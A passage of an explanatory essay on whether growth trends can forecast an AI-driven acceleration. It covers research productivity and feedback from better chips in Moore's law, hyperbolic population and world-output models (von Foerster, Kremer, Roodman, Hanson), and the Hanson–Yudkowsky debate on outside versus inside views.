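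Guzey and colleagues offer this as an exercise and say they don't believe research effort stayed constant. Their talent adjustment is the weakest step, because it rests on a guess about how many gifted people left. But they are right that dividing by wages corrects for talent only if pay reflects what people produce. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned 1.22 times the average for male graduates. Bloom and colleagues replied by asking whether anyone really believes that the number of researchers working on Moore's law, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 as in 2005.

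Another criticism is that the measured change in research productivity depends on how an idea is defined. If each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, researchers became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Guzey and colleagues calculate that chips were gaining transistors 1.16 million times as fast at the end of the period, so if each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, researchers became 64,000 times more productive. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly questions why exponential growth should be the default. It says it is unsurprising that doubling a chip's density takes far more people when the chip is already about 32 million times as dense.

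The definition of an idea affects the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but not the forecast. With λ at 1, the growth law implies that the transistors added per researcher each year rise as A^(1−β). If A rises 1.16 million-fold and β is 0.207, they rise 64,000-fold. The same equation describes both this rise and ideas getting harder to find, so extending it gives the same curve whichever definition is used.

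A forecaster should worry more about whether β will stay the same. *Below the Surface* (2026) notes that Moore's law faces physical limits and rising costs, whose effects are hard to separate. A physical limit could leave β low for decades and then raise it sharply.

### What the fitted value contains

Bloom and colleagues count the people that research budgets could have hired, without adjusting for the better computers those people had every year. They say that ideas from other fields would show up in their figures as higher research productivity. Help from better computers would show up in the same way, so the 18-fold fall in research productivity is what remains after that help.

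The growth law shows how much this matters. Write E for the effort they measured. If better chips made each researcher more effective, with a feedback strength of κ₀, then effective effort was R = E × A^κ₀. Putting this into the growth law gives

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−(β − λκ₀))

So anyone who fits the law to measured effort and density gets β − λκ₀ instead of β. When λ is 1, this expression is about 0.2, but, as with the slowdown of Moore's law, we can't tell from the data how large each term is. The same 0.2 could come from a β of 0.2 with no feedback or a β of 1 with strong feedback of 0.8.

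If κ stays at κ₀ and measured effort keeps growing 6.8 percent a year, the forecast is 35 percent a year in both cases. Under these conditions, Tyler is right that the trend already includes the feedback, and a forecaster who added extra growth for computer-aided design would count it twice.

The trend does not account for a rise in κ. If κ increases by 0.1 and stays there, the fitted value drops from 0.2 to 0.1, and growth eventually settles at about 70 percent a year instead of 35. The change is slow, with growth reaching about 47 percent after ten years. If κ increases by 0.3 instead, the fitted value becomes negative, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula goes to infinity after about 16 years.

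Tyler could reply that machines have been taking over more of the work all along, so the trend already includes a rising κ. But with steadily growing effort and a constant β, a rising κ would have bent the line upward. The line stayed roughly straight, so either κ did not rise much or progress also became harder at a faster rate. Extending the line assumes the same balance will continue.

The stronger past feedback was, the less κ can still rise. If computers did all the research and research speed were proportional to chip quality, κ would be 1. The table shows what the same history implies in that case, assuming λ is 1 and effort from outside the loop stops growing.

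| Past feedback κ₀ | Implied β | Length of each doubling relative to the one before, with full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.07 |

If there was no feedback in the past and the next doubling took 24 months, all further doublings together would take less than five years. If κ₀ was 0.8, full automation would give ordinary exponential growth, and if it was 0.9, growth would gradually slow.

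This affects one of Yudkowsky's main arguments, that any regular curve of rising difficulty steep enough to prevent an intelligence explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers progressed much more slowly than they did. If there was no past feedback, the figures support him. Preventing the explosion would take a β of at least 1, and with a β of 1, an 18-fold rise in effort would have made chips only 18 times as dense. Matching the real increase would have taken more than a million times as many researchers. But if computers were already helping with a strength of 0.8, a β of 1 fits the record. The stronger the past feedback was, the more Tyler's point that engineers never worked alone weakens Yudkowsky's argument.

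The available guesses put κ₀ well below 0.8. Yudkowsky's guess about Intel implied a κ of about 0.01. The design tools on the ITRS list raised output per designer by about 8 percent a year, and dividing 8 by 35 gives about 0.2, even if the tools were entirely due to better chips. Both this figure and the former Intel engineer's much higher estimate cover only the design step. Nobody has measured κ₀ for manufacturing research, on which density mainly depends.

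### Half, nine tenths and all of the work

Machines could take over research gradually and still change the trend abruptly. Suppose a research project takes a person 100 hours, the tasks have to be done one after another, and machines can do some of them 100 times as fast. If machines do half of the tasks, the person still needs 50 hours and the machines need half an hour. The table also shows the effect of making the machines another ten times faster. Its last column gives κ, the feedback strength over that tenfold improvement.

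| Share of tasks automated | Hours with machines 100 times as fast | Hours with machines 1,000 times as fast | Speed-up from the better machines | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 50.05 | 1.01 | 0.004 |
| 90% | 10.9 | 10.09 | 1.08 | 0.03 |
| 99% | 1.99 | 1.10 | 1.81 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed of research, and automating the next four tenths makes it almost five times as fast again. With a tenth of the work left, better machines hardly help, because nearly all the time goes to the tasks people still do. Each further improvement in the machines speeds up research in full only when machines do everything. Automating the last tenth speeds up research by a further factor of 11 if machines are 100 times as fast as people, and by 101 if they are 1,000 times as fast.

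Feedback can be strong for a while before that. When machines are only as fast as people, automating 90 percent of the tasks gives a κ of 0.9. κ falls to about 0.5 once the machines are ten times as fast as people, and to less than 0.1 once they are a hundred times as fast. Progress would speed up and then slow down again, as in Cunningham and colleagues' example of the two algorithms.

Tyler expects machines to overtake people one domain at a time, as they already have in chess and in factoring large numbers, and he doubts that "human level" has a definite meaning. Yudkowsky describes a similar scenario, which he attributes roughly to Hanson. AI does a small part of the world's thinking at first, its share grows as it gets cheaper, and economic growth speeds up gradually. In the example, though, a steady takeover speeds up the project very unevenly. If machines 100 times as fast as people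 take over another 10 percent of the tasks each year, the project shrinks from 50.5 hours to 40.6, 30.7, 20.8, 10.9 and finally 1 hour.

The result depends on how well machines can substitute for people. In the example, no amount of fast machine work can replace a missing hour of human work. Economists often use a formula that allows some substitution, in which κ equals the share of the work that machines do. κ is then 0.5 when machines do half the work, 0.9 when they do nine tenths and 1 when they do all of it, without a jump at full automation. If that formula holds, raising the machines' share by 20 percentage points would be enough to cancel the fitted value of 0.2.

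The history of chip design looks more like the first case. When software took over drawing circuits, checking them became the larger part of the work. If that is typical, κ₀ could have stayed low through decades of automation, even though computers were doing most of the steps. We could then learn little from the trend about what happens when computers do the rest.

### Data that could separate the laws

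More years of the same kind of data would not help much. Time, spending and density all grew at steady rates, so a statistical fit can't show how much each contributed to progress, just as it can't separate Moore's law from Wright's law when production grows exponentially. The laws make different predictions only when one of these quantities departs from its usual trend. The table gives the increase in density over ten years under each of the laws from *Underconstrained Abstractions*, with the diminishing-returns parameter set to 0.2 in the law based on investment.

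| Progress depends on | Everything continues as before | Research spending stops growing | Researchers think twice as fast, at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 32-fold | 32-fold | 32-fold |
| Investment | 32-fold | 14-fold | 32-fold |
| Thinking time | 32-fold | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |

A pause in spending growth could test the law based on investment, provided that companies did not pause for reasons related to the difficulty of the research. But 14-fold and 32-fold differ by a factor of only 2.3, while the typical error in Farmer and Lafond's ten-year forecasts for transistor costs was a factor of about 3. A researcher would therefore need many such episodes, perhaps from different companies or parts of the manufacturing process.

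To separate β from κ₀, a company could give randomly chosen teams computers or design software from several years earlier and compare their progress with that of teams using current tools. If tools twice as good made research 10 percent faster, κ₀ would be about 0.14 and β about 0.34.

Yudkowsky expects researchers' speed to matter more than their number, because a hundred people working for a year can't replace ten people working for ten years. A laboratory can't make human researchers think twice as fast, but it could do this with AI researchers. To test Yudkowsky's claim, it could run the same AI system on the same problems with the same total computing power, once as many slow copies and once as fewer fast ones. If both made equal progress, a forecaster could treat speed and numbers as one quantity, as Bloom and colleagues do with spending.

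To forecast κ itself, researchers would need a record of which tasks people still do and how long these take. In the 100-hour project, a forecaster who knew only that machines had taken over 90 percent of the tasks could not tell whether the next improvement would matter. It probably would if the remaining 10 hours of human work had been shrinking every year. But if they had stayed at 10 while the machines became ten times faster, the human tasks would be limiting how fast the project could go.

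## Population and economic growth as earlier tests

World population followed a feedback trend for far longer than computer chips have. For thousands of years, its growth rate rose as the population grew, but this pattern ended over a few decades. Some forecasters extend such long records by fitting one accelerating curve to the whole history. Others treat each lasting change in the growth rate as a single observation and try to forecast the next change.

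### A formula that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* that gave doomsday a date: Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years and fitted hyperbolic growth to them. With N for the number of people and t for the year, the result was

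N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because the exponent is close to 1, the formula gives a population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left before the population becomes infinite. Its results typically differed from the population estimates by about 7 percent, and the team put the uncertainty in the date of infinite population at 5.5 years.

Von Foerster and his colleagues were partly joking. News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* points out that the date they predicted was von Foerster's 115th birthday, and that *Time* reported soon after publication that he did not expect an infinite population. He wanted to dramatize where rapid growth leads.

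Still, a hyperbola was a better choice than an exponential for most of the record. The population table in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gives 170 million people in the year 1 and 545 million in 1600, an average growth rate of 0.07 percent a year. A forecaster in 1600 who extended that rate would have expected about 710 million people in 1960, but there were 3 billion.

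The next table compares the formula with what happened after 1960. The actual figures up to 1990 are Kremer's, and those for 2020 are rounded.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth over the previous decade, formula | Yearly growth over the previous decade, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
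| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | nearly 8 | 8.9% | about 1% |

For thirty years the formula's population figures were too low. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s they were closer than many demographers' projections, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By then actual growth had dropped below the formula's rate, but the population stayed above the formula's figure for a few more years because it had been well above it when growth slowed. IBTimes UK dates the crossing to about 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still above the formula's figure in 1994. Someone who checked only the total population would have noticed the slower growth more than ten years late.

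The date was also less certain than a margin of 5.5 years suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the formula, shows that a doomsday around 2100 fits the old data reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17. The margin assumes that the formula is right and measures only how precisely the data determine its parameters.

### More people, more ideas, more food

Von Foerster and his colleagues attributed the acceleration to cooperation. Animals compete for food, so crowding slows their growth, but people can communicate and work together, so a larger population may cope better with nature.

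Michael Kremer, an economist, proposed a more specific loop. An idea costs the same to find however many people later use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will therefore produce twice as many ideas. Better technology then produces more food, and the population grows until living standards fall back to the level at which births and deaths balance. With A for technology and p for population,

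growth rate of A = g × p

p = constant × A^(1/(1 − α))

Here g is research productivity per person, and 1 − α is the share of output that goes to landowners. Kremer considers one third a high estimate of that share, so a 1 percent improvement in technology supports at least 3 percent more people. People are the research effort in this model, so the feedback strength κ is at least 3. The percentage growth rate of the population is then proportional to its size, which gives von Foerster's curve.

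Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line put growth close to zero at zero population, as the model implies. But this result largely repeated the pattern von Foerster's team had already found, so it could not show that ideas were the cause.

Kremer's second test is more informative. When the ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have progressed faster, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but its people lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants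 of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the five regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 120.

That calculation assumes the regions differed only in size, though they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. The model predicts the regions' ranking better than their actual densities. When Kremer set g to match the Old World, he got a density of 0.056 for the Americas, a sixth of the actual figure, and the value of g he needed was about six times what the world data suggest. The test supports some effect of population on technology but doesn't measure it well.

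### How the loop broke

In Kremer's full model, the loop eventually ends itself. As the population grows, technology improves ever faster, until people can't have children quickly enough to use up the gains. Income per person then rises, and above some income level, people have fewer children as they get richer. Kremer lists several possible reasons, including higher wages, which make time spent on children more expensive, and the growing importance of education.

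World fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to UN figures in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted by News.at, says population growth also slowed because much of the earlier acceleration came from falling child mortality, and once most children survived, little further gain was possible. The UN now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

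Demographers call this change from high to low birth and death rates the demographic transition. The growth law shows how much it matters. Kremer looked for values of λ and β that fit both the old acceleration and modern conditions, which he took to be population growth of 1 percent a year and productivity growth of 2 percent in the leading economies. He got a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. With κ at 3, λκ − β is 3.0 and growth is strongly hyperbolic. If better technology no longer leads to more people, κ is 0 and technology grows at λn/β, which is 1.2 × 1 / 0.6, or 2 percent a year. The parameters for research are the same before and after, and only the link from technology to population has changed. (Kremer chose two parameters to match two facts, so the agreement is no test of the model.)

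Nothing in the curve up to 1960 pointed to this change. Growth was faster than ever, and faster than the formula predicted. Even in 1993, with data up to 1990, Kremer's preferred statistical test found little evidence of a break in 1970, although a version that weighted all periods equally did find one. A forecaster had to look at the causes to foresee the change. Birth rates in Europe's richer countries had been falling since the nineteenth century, though the baby boom after the Second World War made that easier to overlook.

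### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He also added randomness, so that history could have gone differently. An epidemic, for example, might have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Informally, with y for world output,

growth rate of y = s × y^B + δ + random shock

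The exponent B measures how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy, and δ covers gains and losses from outside the loop, such as decay. If B is 0, size has no effect and growth is exponential on average. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC, so doubling output raises the first term by 46 percent.

He had expected that randomness might make an explosion possible without making it certain. Instead, the fitted model gives a probability of about 10^−69 that output never goes to infinity, and the median date for the explosion is 2047. With data going back a million years, the median is 2041 or 2060, depending on whether he used one figure per decade or one per year after 1950.

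The ancient data are poor, but the forecast is not very sensitive to them. When Roodman multiplied the oldest figures by 2.7 and later ones by progressively less, the median moved to 2043, and when he divided instead, it moved to 2050. A more serious problem is that the sources are not independent. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison, whose output estimates Roodman used, took many of his early population figures from the same 1978 atlas that Kremer used. Roodman also filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. His early output series is therefore partly derived from the population series, so its acceleration is not separate evidence.

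The recent data raise more doubt about the forecast. Without shocks or decay, a hyperbola with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 grows at a rate of 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5 percent a year, in 2019. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growth of only about 3.6 percent a year. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The doubling time fell from 1,000 years to 15 years for the doubling that ended in 1975, but the next doubling took 20 years and the one after that took even longer. Output had fallen behind its hyperbola, much as population growth had by the 1980s.

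Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output, and he acknowledges that a model with one variable is incomplete. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up greatly or collapse. In his view, economists can easily explain long-run acceleration, but their models produce steady growth only if they assume that some input grows steadily by itself. An Open Philanthropy post on his work adds that other slowdowns in history each ended in a burst of innovation.

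Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the demographic transition can explain both the acceleration of growth over 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the last 150. More output led to more workers before the transition but not after it. On this account, the slowdown will last unless output can buy a substitute for additional people. Davidson suggests that AI able to do human work could be that substitute.

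### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, rejects a single accelerating curve and describes history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. For world output since two million BC, he reports that the best-fitting hyperbola missed the data by 10 percent on average and reached infinity in 2004, while a combination of three exponentials missed by only 1.7 percent. The combination had eight adjustable parameters, against three for a simple hyperbola, so some of the improvement was to be expected.

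The table gives the modes from Hanson's May 2000 revision. He placed the growth of animal brains, measured by the largest brain size, before the three economic modes.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Largest contribution from | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 250 |
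| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 |

The 6.3-year doubling time was a projection. The economy was then doubling about every 15 years, and Hanson attributed the slower growth to a slow transition from farming to industry that was only half complete.

If the next mode is faster by one of the same three factors, its doubling time will be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. To estimate when it would begin, Hanson used the amount the economy had grown in each earlier mode before the next took over. This gave 1976 and 1996, which had already passed when he wrote, and 2072, which was based on animal brains. Counting the growth in another way gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. He thought the size of the change was more predictable than its timing, and in the abstract of the December 2000 version he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

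Hanson explained the transitions by scale. He suggested that a new growth mode might not work until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or that a larger economy might make more attempts at finding one. He also allowed that the economy might be close to fundamental limits, in which case no faster mode would come.

### How much three transitions can show

Hanson's forecast of a doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks comes from three observations, one of which concerns animal brains instead of economic output. If the number of times the doubling time halves at each transition follows a normal distribution, the usual formula for predicting one more observation from three gives a 95 percent range from half a week to seven weeks. Using only farming and industry widens the range to between an hour and a half and seven years, with no speed-up at the upper end. The precision of the forecast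 therefore depends on including the transition involving animal brains, which Hanson calls not directly comparable.

The forecast also depends on the choice of model. Hanson tried adding four exponentials, which fitted almost equally well, with an average error of 1.8 percent. This version split the industrial revolution into two steps and gave a next doubling time of about three weeks to four years. A short announcement of his first results, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gives one month to four years. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* cites a later paper by Hanson in which growth became about 250 times faster with farming but only 60 times faster with industry. These versions cover the same history, so their differences show how much the result depends on where one draws the boundaries between growth periods.

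For the hunting mode, Hanson relied on two rough population estimates, ten thousand people in two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman found that the second seems to contain an arithmetic error, since the area and density used to calculate it multiply to 9.65 million. But this estimate hardly affects the average growth rate over the whole period, which depends mainly on the first and last figures. Kremer's older data start with 125,000 people in one million BC and reach 4 million in 10,000 BC, which implies a doubling about every 200,000 years, close to Hanson's 224,000.

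Hanson also tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred model predicted only 22-fold. With Hanson's published parameters, the preferred model also predicts that world output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but Roodman's figures show that it only doubled. Growth had not begun to approach the predicted 6.3-year doubling time, so that number, from which Hanson calculated the next mode, may be wrong.

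Yudkowsky objected for a different reason, doubting that economic output shows why such events mattered. He did use the same kind of events as a standard in his 2008 debate with Hanson, where he said UberTool would need something comparable to the invention of animal or human brains to succeed. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he conceded that farming was a watershed, but argued that a hundred times as many people probably did not produce a hundred times as much useful thought, especially before writing. He thought farming mattered because it led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing. If he is right, the size of one jump in output is a poor guide to the size of the next, because each had different causes.

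*A note on historical economic growth* points out that the fast growth since the industrial revolution could be either a new mode or part of a continuous acceleration. If Kremer's loop caused the acceleration, the loop stopped working when fertility fell, and there is no reason to expect another jump until something replaces it. On Hanson's account, growth is normally steady between transitions, so the slowdown since the 1970s is not evidence against a new transition.

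The funder now called Coefficient Giving, which published Davidson's report, offers an argument from ignorance for people who trust neither explanation. Growth has become much faster over history for reasons nobody fully understands, so a forecaster should give some probability to its happening again. This argument is a reason not to rule out another jump, but it includes no date or doubling time.

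## Whether past data can test a new idea

Hanson and Roodman could compare their growth formulas with historical data. Nobody can test the idea of rapidly self-improving machines this way, because no such machine existed in the years the data cover. So in 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about method, particularly how much confidence a new idea deserves before anyone can observe what it describes.

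### Hanson's rule

Hanson gave his answer in "Test Near, Apply Far", one of the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collect in their book. His argument has four steps:

1. People can very easily invent new concepts, mechanisms and theories.
2. Most of these are wrong or useless, however convincing they sound.
3. Only data can sort the good ones from the bad, and this is easiest in familiar cases, where people know a lot.
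4. When people reason about something unfamiliar, their confidence in a concept should therefore depend on how well it has worked in familiar cases.

"Far is just the wrong place to try new things", he concluded.

To see why the second step matters, suppose people invent 1,000 concepts, of which 10 are sound. A sound concept passes any one test nine times out of ten, and an unsound one passes by luck one time in ten.

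| Independent tests passed | Sound concepts left | Unsound concepts left | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 1.0 | 88% |

An idea that has passed one test is still probably wrong, because so many of the ideas were wrong to begin with. After three tests, it has an 88 percent chance of being right, at least for cases like those in the tests. If only half of the ideas that are right for those cases also work in the unfamiliar case, the chance that it works there is 44 percent.

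Hanson did not want to ban untested concepts. He said that how well a concept has been tested and how far the new case is from the familiar one are both matters of degree, and that confidence should reflect both. A "near" case can also be physically distant. Astronomers tested Newton's theory of gravity on the planets because they had better data on planets than on the weak pull between objects in a laboratory.

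In a later essay, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson says his main criticism of discussions about AI risk is that they lack such testing. He thinks educated people trust abstract concepts too much, partly because schools reward students for using them fluently. He suggests trying a concept on many examples and checking whether related concepts lead to the same answer when applied to the same thing. He adds that there is no general method and that each academic field has its own tests.

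### Engelbart's team

Hanson used the familiar case of the engineer Douglas Engelbart to discuss the idea of a team that improves its own tools until it leaves everyone else behind. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later he showed the results to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The demonstration included linked text, email, video conferencing and the first computer mouse the public had seen.

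Hanson considered Engelbart's case close to ideal for a runaway process, because Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone and led a skilled team for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it.

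Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart's team and the first human brains largely to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term and saw no reason why AI systems would build on their own successes more than human teams do.

Engelbart's case is good evidence against the idea that a small group can get far ahead with better office tools. But the people in his team still did the thinking. Better tools could speed up typing, searching and sharing documents, and after that the remaining human work would have limited how fast the team could go, as in the 100-hour project described earlier. The case therefore suggests a low feedback strength for tools of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about a system that also does the thinking, and the loss of funding makes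 it hard to know how far the team could have gone.

### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky's alternative to Hanson's rule was to match the method to the problem. In "The Weak Inside View" he distinguished three situations.

In some cases people understand every part precisely and can calculate how a whole that has never existed before will behave. Engineers worked out the path of the first moon rocket before its launch, and they check a chip design before anyone makes the chip. In other cases people have done much the same task many times, but optimism and unforeseen trouble spoil their plans, so they should take the outside view and expect roughly what happened before. In a third kind of case, the situation is new and the underlying causes have changed. Yudkowsky thought that the outside view fails here too, because people cannot agree on which past cases are similar. The best they can do is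 to picture the causes at work and draw loose conclusions where nearly all the considerations point the same way.

He put self-improving AI in the last group. He was willing to predict that progress would speed up if researchers thought a million times as fast, and said he would be "downright indignant" if such researchers made slower progress than people. But he would not predict how much progress would speed up, or even that growth would remain exponential.

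Yudkowsky then asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the next growth mode did not fit his series. Hanson put the chance at between a quarter and a half, which he called one or two bits of surprise. (The number of bits is log₂ of one divided by the probability, so a coin landing heads is one bit and two heads in a row are two.) So he was much less confident in his forecast than its precise doubling times might suggest.

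Yudkowsky wondered how the two methods had compared in the past when they disagreed, but could not think of a case. Moore's 1975 forecast and the slowdown in population growth come close, because the causes were a better guide than the curve. But in both cases forecasters had data on the cause that was changing, so neither shows how well people can judge a cause that has not operated yet.

### Which past cases count as similar

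*The Outside View's Domain*, an earlier dialogue by Yudkowsky, deals with disputes over which cases are similar. Plato argues that life follows death because waking follows sleep, and he calls this the outside view. His opponent replies that life might instead resemble a candle, which burns down and does not light again. Each finds his own comparison obvious but cannot use it to convince the other. If they argued about what happens inside a living body, they might at least find something to test. Plato answers that this could merely help them agree on something false.

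Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, where he called it "reference class tennis". A reader had grouped the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which had been wrong by the reader's count. Hanson compared it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that, if he had to choose a comparison, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design. The reader's comparison implies no change, Hanson's implies a faster economy, and Yudkowsky's implies a complete break with the past.

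Yudkowsky contrasted this with the experiments that gave the outside view its good reputation. In one, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Christmas shopping changes little from year to year, so past results are a good forecast. He saw no reason to conclude from such experiments that a few episodes spread over 600 million years should override every argument about how AI works.

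Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion with his growth modes and had also addressed Yudkowsky's other arguments at length. He said the two views lie on a continuum, with outside views using concepts close to easily observed features and inside views using more hidden concepts and longer chains of inference. In both cases, he said, one should ask how reliable the concepts have been. This is a fair answer, but it does not settle which of the three comparisons to use, because farming and the existence of life are both easily observed.

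Sometimes it helps to divide the question. A commenter on the earlier dialogue suggested using the outside view for how much progress a small team will make towards powerful AI, and an inside view for how powerful AI could become. Many small teams have had large ambitions, so there is a usable record for answering the first question.

### The first replicator and the human brain

Yudkowsky's strongest examples against Hanson's rule are events that no one would have predicted using tested concepts. For billions of years after the Big Bang, stars formed and burned out, and long-lived stars did not pass on their characteristics to other stars. Then, on Earth at least, a molecule or a set of chemicals began to copy itself.

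He illustrated the change with invented numbers. If the chance of such a pattern forming by accident is 10⁻³⁰ and it makes ten billion copies of itself, it becomes 10¹⁰ times as common. More importantly, some of the copies contained errors, and a few of the altered copies replicated better, so the process could find improvements and build on them. Any mountain on the early Earth probably weighed far more than all the copies together, so an observer who tracked only mass would have missed the change.

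Yudkowsky argued that nobody could have foreseen it by extending a trend, and that an observer would have had to work out what copying with errors can do. He did not claim that he would have foreseen it himself. He then asked how Hanson would have forecast human intelligence using only concepts testable before humans appeared.

Hanson replied that it is very hard to say what evidence such an observer would have had, and that for some possible observers it might not have been enough to make a decent forecast. So he accepted that his rule can miss the most important events in history. But this does not show that another rule would have done better. An observer free to use untested concepts could have invented thousands of stories about what stars or molecules might do next, with no way to pick out the true one. The examples are therefore a reason to allow for surprises in general, but they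 don't support predicting any particular one.

### Moore's law with machine researchers in 1970

Yudkowsky also asked a question closer to the dispute, which was whether Moore's law would have gone differently if the computers of 1970 had been just powerful enough to run a researcher as capable as a human, at human speed. He asked which concepts, tested by hundreds of other scholars, Hanson would use to answer.

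Hanson pointed to his growth model with machine workers, which he called early and crude but promising. Yudkowsky replied that the model did not even include minds faster than human ones. He asked how many new assumptions someone could add to a standard model before it became untested, and whether Hanson would accept an equally small change that led to the opposite conclusion.

Hanson said that economists usually start with a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. Yudkowsky objected that these are not interchangeable in research. With chips 100 times as fast, a laboratory could run the same researchers 100 times as fast, run 100 times as many, or choose any mixture of the two. It would choose whatever worked best, so he argued that the effect must be at least as great as giving the original researchers 100 times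 as long. This holds only if their experiments and equipment speed up as well. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed separately.

The possible answers to the 1970 question are far apart. In the main version of Hanson's model, the price of computers would have kept halving every two years. The growth law instead goes to infinity in the second half of 1973 if progress depends on researchers' thinking time, machines do all the research, and diminishing returns are 0.2, the value fitted to past spending on chips. Factories and experiments would have slowed progress long before then, but past data do not show by how much.

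So Hanson's model only partly meets his own standard, because a model built entirely from tested parts can still get its main result from an untested choice between them. Economists have tested the components of his model on human economies for decades. But its answer to the 1970 question depends on whether faster computers speed up research on computers, and Hanson assumed the answer. In his other version, which uses equally standard parts, growth can accelerate without limit.

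### Averaging over models, and Popper's objection

Another participant asked why anyone had to pick one model. A forecaster could give each a probability and average their predictions. This is standard in Bayesian statistics, where people update the probabilities of rival theories with the formula

new odds = old odds × (how well theory 1 predicted the data / how well theory 2 did)

If two theories fit the past equally well, the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. In the earlier example, where researchers think twice as fast for ten years, two of the laws predict a 32-fold increase in chip density and the third predicts 1,024-fold. A forecaster who gives the third law a probability of 1 percent expects a 42-fold increase on average, and one who gives it 10 percent expects 131-fold. More data of the old kind would not narrow the gap between their forecasts.

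Averaging keeps a forecaster from treating one attractive model as certain. It also clarifies the disagreement between Hanson, who in effect gives little-tested models a low starting probability because people invent so many of them, and Yudkowsky, who gives more weight to how lopsided the argument seems. The same participant suggested that academics may insist on tested models partly to stop people from choosing a model because its predictions are exciting. That would be a good reason to insist on them, even if doing so sometimes excludes a true idea.

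The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general objection to forecasting in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who could describe tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. History is therefore unpredictable to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

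Popper's argument rules out forecasting the content of discoveries, but not necessarily their pace. Farmer and Lafond forecast the cost of solar modules without knowing which inventions would lower it, and their error band proved about right across many technologies. Popper allowed that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. But pace is harder to separate from content when a technology improves itself, because a discovery may change how researchers make later discoveries, and the pace then depends on what they find.

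### Fitting the past, testing the parts and predicting in advance

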